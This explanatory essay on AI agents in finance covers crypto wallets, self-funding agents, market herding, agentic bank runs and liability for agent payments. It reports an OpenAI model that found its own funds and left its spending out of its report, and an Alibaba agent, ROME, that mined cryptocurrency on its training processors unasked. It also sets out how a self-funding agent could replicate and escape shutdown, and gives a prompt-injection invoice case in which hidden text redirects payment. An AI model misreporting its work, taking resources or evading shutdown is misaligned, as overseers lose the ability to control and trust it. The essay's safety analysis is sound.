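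*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Juels co-edited, works through a mild example of such a bounty, offered for attaching a giant red balloon to the Washington Monument. A language model reads the news and decides whether the claimant has earned the money. The model's provider could therefore block the payment, but only if the model can detect the purpose of the question, and a request to check an article for the words "red balloon" looks innocent.

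An updated version of Marino and Juels's paper also cites real losses, including Lobstar Wilde's accidental gift and an attack that made the trading agent AIXBT send away $100,000 worth of ether. These cases support the claim that losses are hard to reverse, but they provide little evidence about recruiting criminals or evading the police.

Marino and Juels's claim that the harms are new in kind is the weakest step in their argument. A fraudster who receives an instant bank transfer can move the money out within minutes, and human criminals have exploited all four properties for years. Marino and Juels reply that agents add scale, errors and unintended goals, but that seems a better reason to expect more of these harms than to expect different ones. They are right that blockchains make some harms harder to end, because a fraudulent contract can outlast both its maker and the investigation,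 whereas a bank can close a fraudster's account.

### The proposed safeguards

Marino and Juels distinguish between agents that receive cryptocurrency tools from a developer and agents that learn to use cryptocurrency without them. OpenAI's model had a blockchain task but found its own source of funds. According to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, ROME, an experimental agent built by researchers at Alibaba, mined cryptocurrency without being told to. It used processors meant for its training to perform calculations that a blockchain rewards with coins.

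Marino and Juels therefore want developers to test every agent's ability to use cryptocurrency before release, even if it will have no wallet. They also want developers to test whether agents that will have wallets tend to create fraudulent contracts or hide their transactions. Other proposals would limit the damage from mistakes by capping what an agent can hold and spend, requiring a human to co-sign transactions from its wallet, making transactions reversible, and building off switches into contracts. Exchanges and wallet providers would watch for harmful activity, and some platforms would demand proof of human approval, such as a fingerprint, for unusual payments.

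Many blockchain users value the properties that these measures weaken, so Marino and Juels suggest applying the measures only to agents. But pseudonymity hides which accounts belong to agents, so the restrictions would depend on owners volunteering for them, which careful owners might do but an owner planning fraud would not.

### An agent that pays its own bills

The hardest test of the safeguards would be an agent that earns money, pays for its own computing and keeps running after its maker wants it stopped. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026) describes four stages towards such an agent. In the first, a person pays for the agent's computing and can stop it by cutting off access. In the second, the agent covers its own costs but still depends on one host. In the third, it can copy itself to new hosts, and in the fourth, it can also revise its own methods and code when conditions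 change. Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no agent had reached the fourth stage, but they considered it a near-term possibility.

An agent can fund itself if, over some period,

expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts.

Two figures cited by Qu and colleagues suggest that an agent might be able to earn enough to cover its own running costs. One agent earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and the company MiniMax says its M2.5 model costs about $1 an hour to run. That is $168 a week, which would leave $32 for everything else. But the figures come from different systems, and the income figure comes from a LinkedIn post by the agent's owner. Such income would probably also fall if thousands of agents started publishing blogs.

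In 2025, the best agents completed only about 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index benchmark. Models have improved a great deal since then, and GPT-6 Astra's profits in the vending machine simulation suggest that earning money may not remain the main obstacle. An agent might also steal computing power instead of buying it, as ROME did, in which case it would not need a wallet.

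To survive repeated shutdowns, the agent must also start new copies faster than hosts remove old ones. Suppose, using invented rates, that each copy starts another every 10 days on average and is removed after an average of 8 days. Twenty copies would fall to four or five within 60 days. If removal took 12.5 days instead, the twenty would grow to about 66. This calculation assumes that every copy can pay for the next and that hosts remove copies one at a time. A host that recognised the software could delete every copy on its servers at once.

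A maker who wants to profit from the agent has a reason to keep some control over it. If all the copies share a wallet with their maker, the maker can cripple them by emptying it. For this reason, Qu and colleagues expect shared wallets to appear before fully independent ones, though they also expect some people to release independent agents as experiments.

### Does a wallet make an agent independent?

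Some advocates of giving AI agents wallets believe that money would make the agents independent. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that "without financial autonomy, agents remain dependent on human sponsors", and that an agent able to rent its own processors would be "genuinely autonomous".

Allen and colleagues call it a misconception that a cryptocurrency wallet makes an AI agent autonomous, because this confuses automation with two kinds of autonomy. An agent has "intelligence autonomy" if it acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed rules, and "execution autonomy" if nobody can tamper with it or shut it down. A wallet provides neither, and whoever runs the agent's servers can still switch it off, however much money it holds. A wallet does let an agent pay without human approval, which is automation, but conventional payment companies can provide that too.

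The Conway Automaton, a free template for self-funding agents, illustrates their point. Its creator, Sigil, advertises an agent that needs no human operator and follows the rule "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." According to the cryptocurrency newsletter Bankless, the agent monitors its balance, spends less when money is short, and stops when the balance reaches zero. It buys computing from Conway Cloud. Sigil has reported buying more servers for that service, so the supposedly independent agent was renting from its own creator.

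A program can avoid servers by running on the blockchain itself. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes programs that sell digital images and spend the proceeds on making slightly altered copies of themselves, and no hosting company can switch them off. These programs are simple, however. Running a large language model the same way would be prohibitively expensive, so for now an agent capable of running a business needs somebody's servers.

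Some arrangements fall in between, such as the networks Marino and Juels point to, which run agents on many people's machines using hardware that hides a program from the machine's owner. This makes it harder for owners to identify a harmful agent, though they can still unplug their machines.

Allen and colleagues are right in practice only if somebody can find the machines and is willing to stop them. This appears to be true of nearly all agents today. To escape control, a self-funding agent would have to earn more than it spends, rent servers without passing an identity check, and move its keys and memory before the old server shuts down. Allen and colleagues cite tests in which models copied themselves on the same machine, but other models failed to complete the whole process on outside servers, where identity checks were a particular obstacle. Identity checks by cloud companies may therefore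 do more to contain such agents than any restriction on wallets.

The two sides, both of which include Juels, disagree less than they seem to. Allen and colleagues also warn of "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents", and Marino and Juels do not claim that a wallet is enough to create one. However, the rebuttal omits one way that money matters. Abandoned software often stops because its owner no longer pays for the server, but a self-funding agent would keep running until somebody deliberately stopped it. If only the agent had the private key, nobody could then access its money.

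Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a wallet, is the best-known agent to grow rich, though it had a lot of human help. It promoted a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT, and its holding rose to more than $1 million. Qu and colleagues note that most agents of this kind depend on issuing or promoting such coins, which makes them fragile because their income lasts only as long as people find them entertaining.

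### Laundering money and evading sanctions

Money laundering disguises the origin of criminal money, often by passing it through many accounts. Governments rely on banks to identify customers and block suspicious payments. In cryptocurrency, these checks happen mostly at exchanges, where people convert coins into ordinary money. An agent that earns cryptocurrency and spends it with other agents might never use an exchange.

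Marino and Juels worry that agents could learn the tricks human launderers use, such as choosing exchanges with lax checks or using mixers, which pool many people's coins to hide where each payment came from. Simple scripts can already split and forward money, so a language model would help most when laundering requires plausible documents or conversation. The argument is based on how human criminals behave, and there is little public evidence yet of agents laundering money on their own initiative.

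An honest agent could also break the rules by accident. It might sell data to a buyer who pays with stolen coins, or buy from a supplier under sanctions, because a cryptocurrency address does not reveal its owner's name or country. In the United States, a company can face a civil penalty for breaching sanctions even if it did not know it was doing so. An agent can check payees against published lists of sanctioned addresses, but these lists can miss new addresses, which take seconds to create.

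American rules focus on whoever operates a service. In 2013 the Treasury's financial crime agency, FinCEN, classed exchanges, but not ordinary users, as money transmitters, which have to register and check their customers. In 2019 it extended the category to mixers, which gave prosecutors a basis for their case against Roman Storm, a developer of the mixer Tornado Cash. Allen and colleagues explain that the case depended on Storm maintaining the service, rather than just writing its code. If an agent set up and maintained a mixer by itself, it is unclear whom prosecutors could charge, since the law does not recognise the agent as a person.

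### How blockchains can make supervision easier

Most agents that pay through x402 and similar protocols use stablecoins. Allen and colleagues note that Circle and Tether, two of the largest issuers, can freeze tokens and do so in response to sanctions requests. The premise that nobody can block a payment is therefore weakest for the money agents use most. However, the issuer has to act before the agent swaps its stablecoins for something nobody can freeze, such as ether. Marino and Juels also point out that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers despite these powers.

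A public record lets an auditor see every payment from an address without asking the agent or its owner. OpenAI's model left its spending out of its report, but the payment appeared on Sepolia's public record. OpenAI took three months to notice, so a public record is of little use unless somebody checks it. The record also does not show why a payment was made. Gong argues that agents should leave evidence of who authorised a payment, what mandate applied and whether the goods arrived. Most of that evidence has to come from outside the blockchain.

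A smart contract can also hold an agent's money and limit how it is spent. For example, it might let the agent's key authorize payments of up to $50 a day, and only to approved addresses. These limits still apply if a scammer fools the agent. Some of these wallets also let the owner replace a stolen key. However, *OpenAI Just Showed That AI Can Drain a Crypto Wallet… on Purpose* (Harvey, 2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex could drain money from vulnerable smart contracts, including any money that agents keep there.

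Gong aims to increase the number of things people can safely delegate, rather than to give agents as much freedom as possible. A blockchain may give an owner who shares that aim tighter control than a shared bank login, which lets an agent do anything the customer can. But the owner has to choose the limits, and anybody can still create an ordinary wallet and give an agent the only key.

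## Effects on markets and bank deposits

An owner who sets sensible limits and watches an agent closely can still lose money because of what other people's agents do. A market-wide effect is harm that arises even though each agent serves its owner well. For example, if 10,000 people each told an agent to protect their savings, every agent might sell the same fund when its price started to slip. Each sale would be sensible on its own and within the owner's mandate, so an auditor who examined the agents one at a time would find nothing wrong. But together the sales would push the price down, and the last owners to sell would receive far less than if everybody had waited.

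### How a small fall becomes a large one

Market-wide effects depend on correlated behaviour, where many agents act alike at the same time because they share models, data or goals. Human investors also act alike, but a few companies supply most of the language models, and those models have learned from much of the same text. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in a speech on 16 November 2026 that traders who rely on a small group of models trained on overlapping data could respond to news in similar ways, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

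The trouble starts when the agents' response changes the price that they are all watching:

1. Bad news lowers the price of a share.
2. Agents running on similar models read the fall as a warning and sell.
3. Too few people want to buy at the current price, so the price falls again.
4. The agents see the new fall and sell more.

How far the price drops depends on how much new selling each fall causes. Say that each agent sells £1,000 of the share for every 1% its price drops, and that every £10 million of sales lowers the price by another 1%. With 3,000 such agents, a 1% fall brings £3 million of sales, which lower the price by a further 0.3%. If *k* stands for this further fall, here 0.3, then

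total fall = first fall × (1 + *k* + *k*² + …) = first fall ÷ (1 − *k*).

News that initially lowers the price by 2% ends up lowering it by 2.9%. With 8,000 agents, *k* is 0.8 and the same news lowers the price by 10%. The fall beyond the initial 2% is more than nine times as large, with fewer than three times as many agents. With 10,000 agents, the formula sets no limit on the fall, though in practice it would end when the agents ran out of shares to sell or someone decided the price was low enough to buy.

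The agents cause this damage only because they all trade in the same direction. If half of the 8,000 bought whenever the price fell and the other half sold, their trades would cancel out and the fall would stop at 2%.

Speed makes a price fall worse because many buyers wait when the price moves faster than they can find out why. If that halves the number of buyers, £5 million of sales is enough to lower the price by 1%. In the example with 3,000 agents, *k* doubles to 0.6 and the total fall grows from 2.9% to 5%, although the agents behave as before.

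Barr also mentioned manipulated inputs and flaws that many systems share. A false press release could work like a prompt injection against thousands of agents at once. It would not need to contain an instruction, because an agent that believed the news would have a good reason to sell.

### The flash crash of 2010

Financial markets have already had a spiral of this kind, without language models. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices, already down that day, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and then rebounded almost as quickly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission and Commodity Futures Trading Commission published a joint report on the crash that September.

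According to the regulators, an investment firm had set a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts, which are bets on the level of the share index. Its sales were meant to make up 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers trade within fractions of a second, bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. That raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. Other buyers withdrew, and a few shares briefly traded for a cent.

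The exchange in Chicago then automatically paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover. People still argue about how much that program mattered. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel.

The Chicago pause was a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading automatically when prices move too far or too fast. Regulators added more after 2010. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading in all US shares normally stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. Individual shares have their own, shorter pauses.

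Language-model agents could repeat parts of the 2010 flash crash. An agent told to sell a holding by the end of the day might follow the order as literally as the futures program did. Agents can also mistake one another's trading for news, as the program in effect did with trading volume. In 2010, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds. Language models are far slower than trading software such as Knight Capital's, so a similar spiral among agents would probably take minutes or hours, unless they handed the trading to faster software.

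Language-model agents could also spread a fall in prices more widely. Lisa Cook, another Federal Reserve governor, noted in *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System* (2026) that traditional trading algorithms are fast but rigid, while newer AI can adapt to market conditions and analyse text. The 2010 program could sell only what its owners had chosen, but an agent that reads about trouble at one bank can work out which other banks look similar and sell their shares too.

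Whether a circuit breaker would help depends on why the agents are selling. A pause in trading gives people time to notice that nothing has happened and that shares are cheap, which seems to be roughly what ended the 2010 crash. If every agent has read the same news story and judged it to be bad news, all of them will still want to sell when trading resumes. Circuit breakers also exist only where an exchange can impose them. Cryptocurrency trades around the clock on many platforms with no common halt, and no circuit breaker pauses withdrawals from a bank.

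### Do language-model agents follow the herd?

Economists use "herding" more narrowly than "correlated behaviour", to mean ignoring private information and copying other people. This can be sensible. Suppose depositors must decide one after another whether to leave a bank that is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and each has a private hint that is right 70% of the time. The third depositor's hint suggests that the bank is sound, but this depositor has seen the first two leave, presumably because their hints suggested that it was unsound. Each of those two hints multiplies the odds that the bank is unsound by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.33, and the third hint divides the odds by the same number. The resulting odds are 2.33 to 1, or a 70% chance that the bank is unsound.

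The third depositor therefore leaves despite the good hint. Every later depositor is in the same position and leaves too, so nobody learns what their hints were. Economists call this an information cascade. If the bank is sound, there is a 9% chance that the first two hints are both wrong, in which case all the depositors leave a sound bank even though each decision is reasonable.

Copying others makes less sense in a share market, because each sale lowers the price and makes the share a better bargain for the next person. Deposits have no price that falls as people withdraw, so there is less to slow a cascade of withdrawals.

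*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, by the Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025), reports the most careful test of whether language models herd. They repeated an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals. Each trader received private information about an asset's value, saw how earlier traders had acted, and then decided how to trade. Hansen and Lee gave four language models nearly the same instructions that the professionals had received, and averaged the results.

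The models followed their private information in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Cascades made up at most 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. When the models disregarded their own information, they tended to trade against the crowd, which would lower *k* in the price spiral above. Hansen and Lee take this as an early sign that AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles.

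Hansen and Lee also found reasons to doubt that trading firms' agents would behave this way. The models relied too much on their private information, even when other traders' actions contained useful evidence. With added guidance on maximising profit, the models became more willing to follow others where that was the best choice, but they remained reluctant to herd. A firm would probably add such guidance before letting an agent trade.

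The models could also be irrational in a way that people are. They did well when "green" stood for good news and "red" for bad, but very few of their decisions were rational when the colours were swapped, even though the instructions still explained what each colour meant. The models had apparently picked up the human habit of treating green as good and red as bad, and it was strong enough to override the instructions. This is worrying for markets because every copy of the model would have the same habit.

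A larger limitation is that the experiment tests for herding but not for other causes of correlated behaviour. Each trader in the experiment has its own private information, while real agents would often read the same news story. If that story led 8,000 agents to sell, they would not be herding in the economists' sense, because none of them would be copying the others. Hansen and Lee state that they leave out the risk of everyone using similar models, which the Financial Stability Board, a body that coordinates financial regulators, had raised in 2024. Their result is reassuring about panics that spread by imitation, but it provides little evidence about agents that think alike to begin with.

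*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested language models in a trading game that reliably produces bubbles and crashes when people play it. Some markets contained a single model and others a mixture. Prices mostly stayed near the asset's fundamental value, meaning what its future income is worth, and most of the models forecast prices better than people did. But the agents' portfolios were more alike than those of human players, which suggests their strategies varied less. This similarity did no harm while the agents valued the asset correctly, but the game gave them all the information they needed to calculate its value, which nobody has for a real share.

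*Machine Spirits* (2026), a newer simulation study, is less reassuring. It concludes that markets with language-model traders can develop in many different ways, and that it is hard to predict whether a bubble will form. Agents trying to maximise their earnings can use sophisticated methods, which may make prices more volatile. The two simulations use different models and designs, so their results do not strictly contradict each other, but a regulator could not safely assume that the calm result is typical.

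How AI agents would affect markets in a crisis remains uncertain. Models of financial risk often assume that investors imitate one another ("herding") more when markets are under stress. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) bases part of its argument about AI agents on that assumption, but notes that no experiment has yet tested it. It also argues that whether herding is rational matters little for safety, since rational and irrational herding both increase losses on the worst days. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a set of comments on Hansen and Lee's paper, Liu argues that AI could either increase or reduce herding, and that the effect on stability could also be positive or negative.

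### What central banks have seen and what they fear

Central banks have issued many warnings about AI agents in markets, but nearly all concern things that have not happened yet. Barr said in the November speech that traders did not yet widely use generative AI to trade autonomously. In May 2026, Cook similarly described financial firms adopting AI first in call centres, compliance and back-office work.

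The Bank of England has been the most persistent in warning about AI agents in markets. In June 2026 its deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned that trading agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison, and might need new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, added that agents could collude and could threaten liquidity, the supply of ready buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Later that month the full committee examined what might happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information or interact with one another, and warned of greater volatility and pressure on liquidity (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

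The International Monetary Fund had reached much the same view in its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024. It expected AI to make markets more efficient in ordinary times but possibly more volatile under stress, and suggested that regulators and exchanges review their circuit breakers. Money and Banking's *On AI and Financial Stability* (2024) expected the AI of the time to amplify existing threats. Agreement among so many institutions is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share one plausible argument and have very little data.

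Some warnings about AI in finance concern risks other than trading agents. In the Federal Reserve's survey for its November 2026 stability report, 87% of contacts named AI as a risk to the financial system. *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (Coglianese, 2026) lists the survey's worries as cyberattacks, complicated borrowing by AI companies, and a fall in share prices if AI earnings disappoint. Boris Vujčić, vice president of the European Central Bank, was also talking mainly about AI as an investment when he warned that funds might have to sell their holdings in a hurry. A crash in AI companies' shares would do just as much harm if no AI agents were trading.

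The Bank of England is also exploring "kill switches" for trading systems, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). Switching off an agent that is selling wildly is clearly useful, but switching off all agents in a falling market is riskier because some of them would be buying. If agents tend to trade against the crowd, as they did in Hansen and Lee's experiment, a general shutdown could remove the buyers the market most needs.

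### The warning about bank deposits

Market-wide effects can arise without anyone trading shares. Banks fund much of their lending with money that customers keep in current (checking) accounts. Most of these accounts pay little or no interest. Customers could earn more elsewhere but rarely move their money, and banks lend it out at a higher rate.

Apollo's *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?*, a September 2026 note by the investment firm's chief economist, Torsten Slok, argues that AI agents could move households' spare cash out of low-interest checking accounts. Checking accounts in the United States pay 0.1% on average. An assistant such as Meta's Muse could soon move this cash automatically into accounts that pay 3.3% to 5.0%. A household with $10,000 would then earn $330 to $500 a year instead of $10. According to 金融界's *“智能体银行挤兑”要来了？* (2026), Slok reasoned that if every household did this,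 banks might lose the low-interest deposits they use to make loans, and the whole financial system would have a problem. The gap in interest rates is real, but Slok is not a neutral observer, because Apollo competes with banks for savings and in lending.

The most widely quoted figures concern three American banks. About $1.6 trillion of the money that customers keep at JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo earns no interest, a sum equal to 16% of the three banks' liabilities. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that paying 3% on this money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. The calculation is

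added cost = balances × (new rate − old rate) = $1.6 trillion × 3% = $48 billion,

and the small difference from $47 billion presumably comes from rounding the balances up.

This is close to a worst case, because it applies the new rate to every dollar. Much of the money probably belongs to businesses that need it within days to pay staff and suppliers, and a household's agent cannot control it. Interest is also deductible, so if the earnings in the comparison are after tax, as headline earnings usually are, the banks would lose about $37 billion of them at the US federal rate of 21%.

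If agents were about to move a quarter of the balances, or $400 billion, banks could keep the money by paying all customers 3%, at a cost of $48 billion. Or they could let it go and borrow the same amount elsewhere, which would cost $16 billion at a 4% rate. On these invented numbers, paying all customers more would cost less than borrowing only if more than three quarters of the money would otherwise leave. For a long time, then, the banks' best response might be to let the most alert customers go, or to offer them a separate account with a better rate.

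JPMorgan seems to be preparing a version of the separate account. Its Smart Cash tool is meant to move clients' money automatically between checking accounts and higher-yielding investment products, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026). The bank would earn less on the cash but keep the customer.

A McKinsey estimate also suggests a smaller loss. *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money* (Mukherjee, 2026) quotes McKinsey's central scenario, in which AI agents put $65 billion of banks' income from household and business deposits at risk worldwide. Three American banks don't hold most of the world's idle deposits, so they couldn't account for $47 billion of that total. McKinsey must therefore expect either that most of the money will stay where it is or that banks will pay much less than 3% to keep it.

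### A slow drain and a sudden run

Most of what Slok describes is customers moving their money to earn a higher interest rate, such as 4%. "Bank run" is a misleading name for this, because in a run people withdraw money out of fear that their bank will fail. The table separates the two kinds of withdrawal.

| | Lasting loss of cheap funding | Sudden run |
|---|---|---|
| Why the money moves | Another account pays more | Depositors fear that the bank will fail |
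| How quickly | Probably over months or years | In days or hours, perhaps minutes with agents |
| Which deposits | Idle cash, including insured savings | Mostly sums above the insurance limit |
| What the bank loses first | Profit | Ready cash |
| What helps | Paying more interest, or borrowing elsewhere | Deposit insurance, and emergency loans from the central bank |

A slow drain of deposits can still make a run more likely. A bank that made long loans at fixed rates cannot charge more for them when it has to pay more for deposits, so its profits shrink and it has less capital to absorb losses. *Bank runs historically not a 'death sentence' for banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied more than 3,000 historical runs and found that weak finances, rather than pure panic, determined whether a run ended in failure. Agents may therefore do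 the most harm to banks that the agents' search for better rates has already weakened.

In the November speech, Barr was talking about a true run, in which agents could detect signs of trouble and move funds by themselves, "potentially accelerating runs that unfold in minutes" (quoted in Charles, 2026, *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*). That would leave little time for a bank to sell assets or for a central bank to arrange a loan. Runs have already become very fast without agents. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its depositors tried to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day.

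*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulated a bank with 15 depositors, each played by a language model. In each of 12 rounds, every depositor chose whether to stay or withdraw, knowing its own position and the state of the bank's finances one round earlier. The bank paid withdrawals from its cash first, then by selling assets at a discount. Each sale left less for the remaining depositors, but the bank would survive if they stayed.

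The bank failed in 77% of the 35 baseline simulations, five for each of seven leading models, although nobody had told the agents to cause trouble. It failed in every run with four of the models, so it must have survived 8 of the 15 runs with the other three. In a similar game, where eight lenders decided in turn whether to renew a company's loans, 83% of runs ended in default. When agents tried to fund a new project together, only 23% of attempts failed, probably because an agent that hesitated did not destroy anything.

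These percentages don't forecast how often real banks would fail, because Fu and colleagues deliberately chose settings in which the outcome could go either way, used the same model for every agent in a run, and included no deposit insurer or central bank. Fifteen worried people might have done no better than the agents. But the result does show that capable models don't automatically work out that they would all be better off staying, or don't predict that the others will work it out.

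Fu and colleagues then let the depositors make binding promises to stay. The bank could offer to pay for these promises or ask for them without payment, or the depositors could form a coalition among themselves. All three approaches helped on average, and the coalition cut the failure rate from 77% to 26% at no cost to the bank. The most important factor was that many depositors committed early, before withdrawals began to trigger more withdrawals. Human depositors could hardly negotiate such a pact in an afternoon, but software agents might, so their speed could help to stop a run as well as worsen one. Real banks would first need a way to enforce the promises, which the simulation did automatically.

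Deposit insurance is the main reason to expect less trouble from households. In the United States, it covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. An agent with accurate information about the rules has no good reason to withdraw an insured $8,000, and it may have better information than a frightened owner would. An agent managing more than $250,000 could spread the money across several banks in advance so that all of it is insured. Companies' balances are often far too large for this. Mukherjee expects software firms to build agents into the systems that corporate treasurers use, and those agents could well determine the speed of the next bank run.

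### Why the money may stay put

The usual objection to Slok is that people mostly haven't moved their cash, even though online banks have long paid better rates and opening an account takes a few minutes. According to *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026), this inertia and technical hurdles make mass withdrawals unlikely any time soon. An agent can only move money it can access, and several of the largest American banks now refuse to let outside agents make transactions.

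Inertia protects bank deposits less well against agents than it did against advertising. A person who wants the best rate today has to keep checking and switching accounts, while the owner of an agent only has to agree once to let it do so. If the maker of a popular assistant turned on automatic switching by default, people would have to make an effort to keep their money where it was. This may be why Vigna (2026), in *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up*, considers Slok only slightly premature.

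The number of users still limits what could happen soon. If each of Muse's roughly 10 million account holders moved $5,000, the total would be $50 billion, or about 3% of the idle deposits at the three large banks. The money would come from many banks, each of which could replace its share with ordinary borrowing, whereas Silicon Valley Bank alone faced withdrawal requests of almost that size in one day.

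*The Agentic Bank Run is coming for banking's cheapest money* (Beliūnas, 2026) argues that most of the money would also stay within the banking system. SoFi, one of the alternatives that Slok named, pays 4.5% and has its own bank, so moving there only shifts a deposit from one bank to another. Money that goes into a fund also tends to return to banks, because the fund uses it to buy bonds or bills and the sellers have to put the proceeds somewhere. Banks as a group would therefore have nearly as much to lend as before, but at a higher cost and from customers who might soon leave again. A small bank could still be hurt if its customers left and did not come back. Beliūnas expects the damage to appear in banks' profits long before it appears in their deposits.

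If the three large banks did have to pay another $47 billion a year in interest, their customers would receive it, and many people would reasonably call that a benefit of AI agents rather than a risk. Some of the money would come from the banks' shareholders, and the rest could come from borrowers, through more expensive loans, or from new fees on accounts that are now free. Customers who don't use an agent would pay those fees and still earn 0.1% interest.

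## Authorisation and who bears the loss

When an agent pays the wrong person and nobody can recover the money, the loss falls on the customer, the bank, the company that made the agent, or the merchant. The agent can't bear the loss because American law does not recognise software as a person, so an agent cannot own property or owe damages, according to an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law described in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026).

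Whether the customer or the bank bears the loss usually depends on whether the payment was authorised, meaning that the law treats the account holder as having consented to it. The bank generally has to refund the cardholder if a thief copies the card and buys a television, but it owes nothing if the cardholder buys the television and regrets it. This rule works well when people make their own payments, because banks are better at keeping thieves out and customers are better at deciding what they want.

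Agents blur the distinction because their owners consent before anyone knows what the payments will be. A customer who sets up a standing order also consents in advance, but fixes the payee, the amount and the dates, so the bank can compare each payment with what the customer agreed to. An instruction to "pay my bills" fixes none of these. An agent can make a payment that falls within its task but that its owner would have refused. The bank may not know what the customer authorised, and bankers discussed this problem at a conference in November 2026 (PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026)).

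### A £900 invoice under UK rules

The Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank, gives the example of a very small firm that lets an agent settle routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to use new bank details, and the agent sends the money there. Nobody at the firm clicked a bad link or approved the payment. Suppose the invoice was for £900.

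RUSI identifies two ways in which the firm might get its money back. The first is to argue that the payment was unauthorised. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. The payer may consent in advance, in whatever form it has agreed with the bank. The bank will argue that the firm consented to a series of invoice payments and that this was one of them. The firm will reply that it consented only to paying its suppliers, and that the recipient was not one of them.

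The firm's reply is stronger if it gave the agent a narrow mandate. RUSI distinguishes authority to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details from a wider discretion to choose who gets the money. But the firm probably gave these limits only to the agent, not to the bank. A court might give little weight to a limit the bank never saw, especially if the agent used the login and security steps the firm had agreed with the bank.

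Another rule in the regulations helps the firm, because the bank cannot necessarily prove consent just by showing that somebody used the correct credentials. However, a further rule can make a customer bear the whole loss from an unauthorised payment if they deliberately or very carelessly failed to protect those credentials. A firm that gave its agent a password in breach of the bank's terms could therefore win the argument about consent and still lose its £900.

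The second route is for victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending money. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund these victims up to £85,000 within five days, as Sakharova explains in *The PSR's new fraud refund rules*. The sending and receiving firms split the cost, and they may deduct up to £100 from a claim. The scheme covers very small businesses as well as consumers, so the firm in the example is eligible and would get back at least £800.

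The second route requires the fraudster to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into making the transfer, but here the fraudster deceived only software. RUSI therefore sees a gap between the two routes, because the payment may be too authorised for the first and involve too little human decision-making for the second.

The bank's two arguments are hard to reconcile, though. To defeat the first claim, it has to treat the agent's decision to pay as the firm's own. But then deceiving the agent should also count as deceiving the firm, and the second claim should succeed. The bank could correctly reply that the two rules differ in wording and purpose, but it would still be asking to treat the agent as the customer only when that saves the bank money.

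Parliament has already dealt with a similar problem in criminal law. English courts had doubted that anybody could deceive a machine, which made it hard to prosecute people who gave false information to automated systems. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a false statement counts even if a person submits it to a device that responds without human involvement. A similar provision in the APP rules would settle the invoice case. Until then, the firm could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides what is fair and reasonable and is not bound by the rules' strict wording.

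The APP scheme covers only bank transfers within the UK, so it would not help if the agent had paid in a stablecoin. It also does not cover mistakes without fraud. If the agent paid a genuine invoice twice, the firm would have to ask the supplier to return the second £900. The law usually entitles people to recover money they paid by mistake, but in practice the supplier has to be honest or at least easy to find.

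### The same invoice in the United States

An American firm would probably do worse, because the main federal rule on unauthorised transfers, Regulation E, protects only accounts held for personal or household purposes. Transfers from a business account mostly fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of state laws. If the bank and the firm have agreed on a reasonable security procedure, and the bank follows it in good faith, the firm usually bears the loss. An agent that logs in properly and passes the security checks would satisfy the procedure even if it was sending the money to a thief.

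The name on the fraudulent invoice would not help the firm much either, because under Citi's *Online User Agreement* (2026) a transfer may be final even if the account number does not belong to the named payee. Customers also acknowledge that Citi's security procedures are "commercially reasonable", the standard Article 4A applies to such procedures.

A household has a better chance of a refund. Regulation E would apply if its agent paid a $900 bill to a fraudster. The household would be entitled to a refund if somebody else had initiated the transfer without authority and the household had not benefited. Its share of an unauthorised loss can be as little as $50 if it reports the loss quickly.

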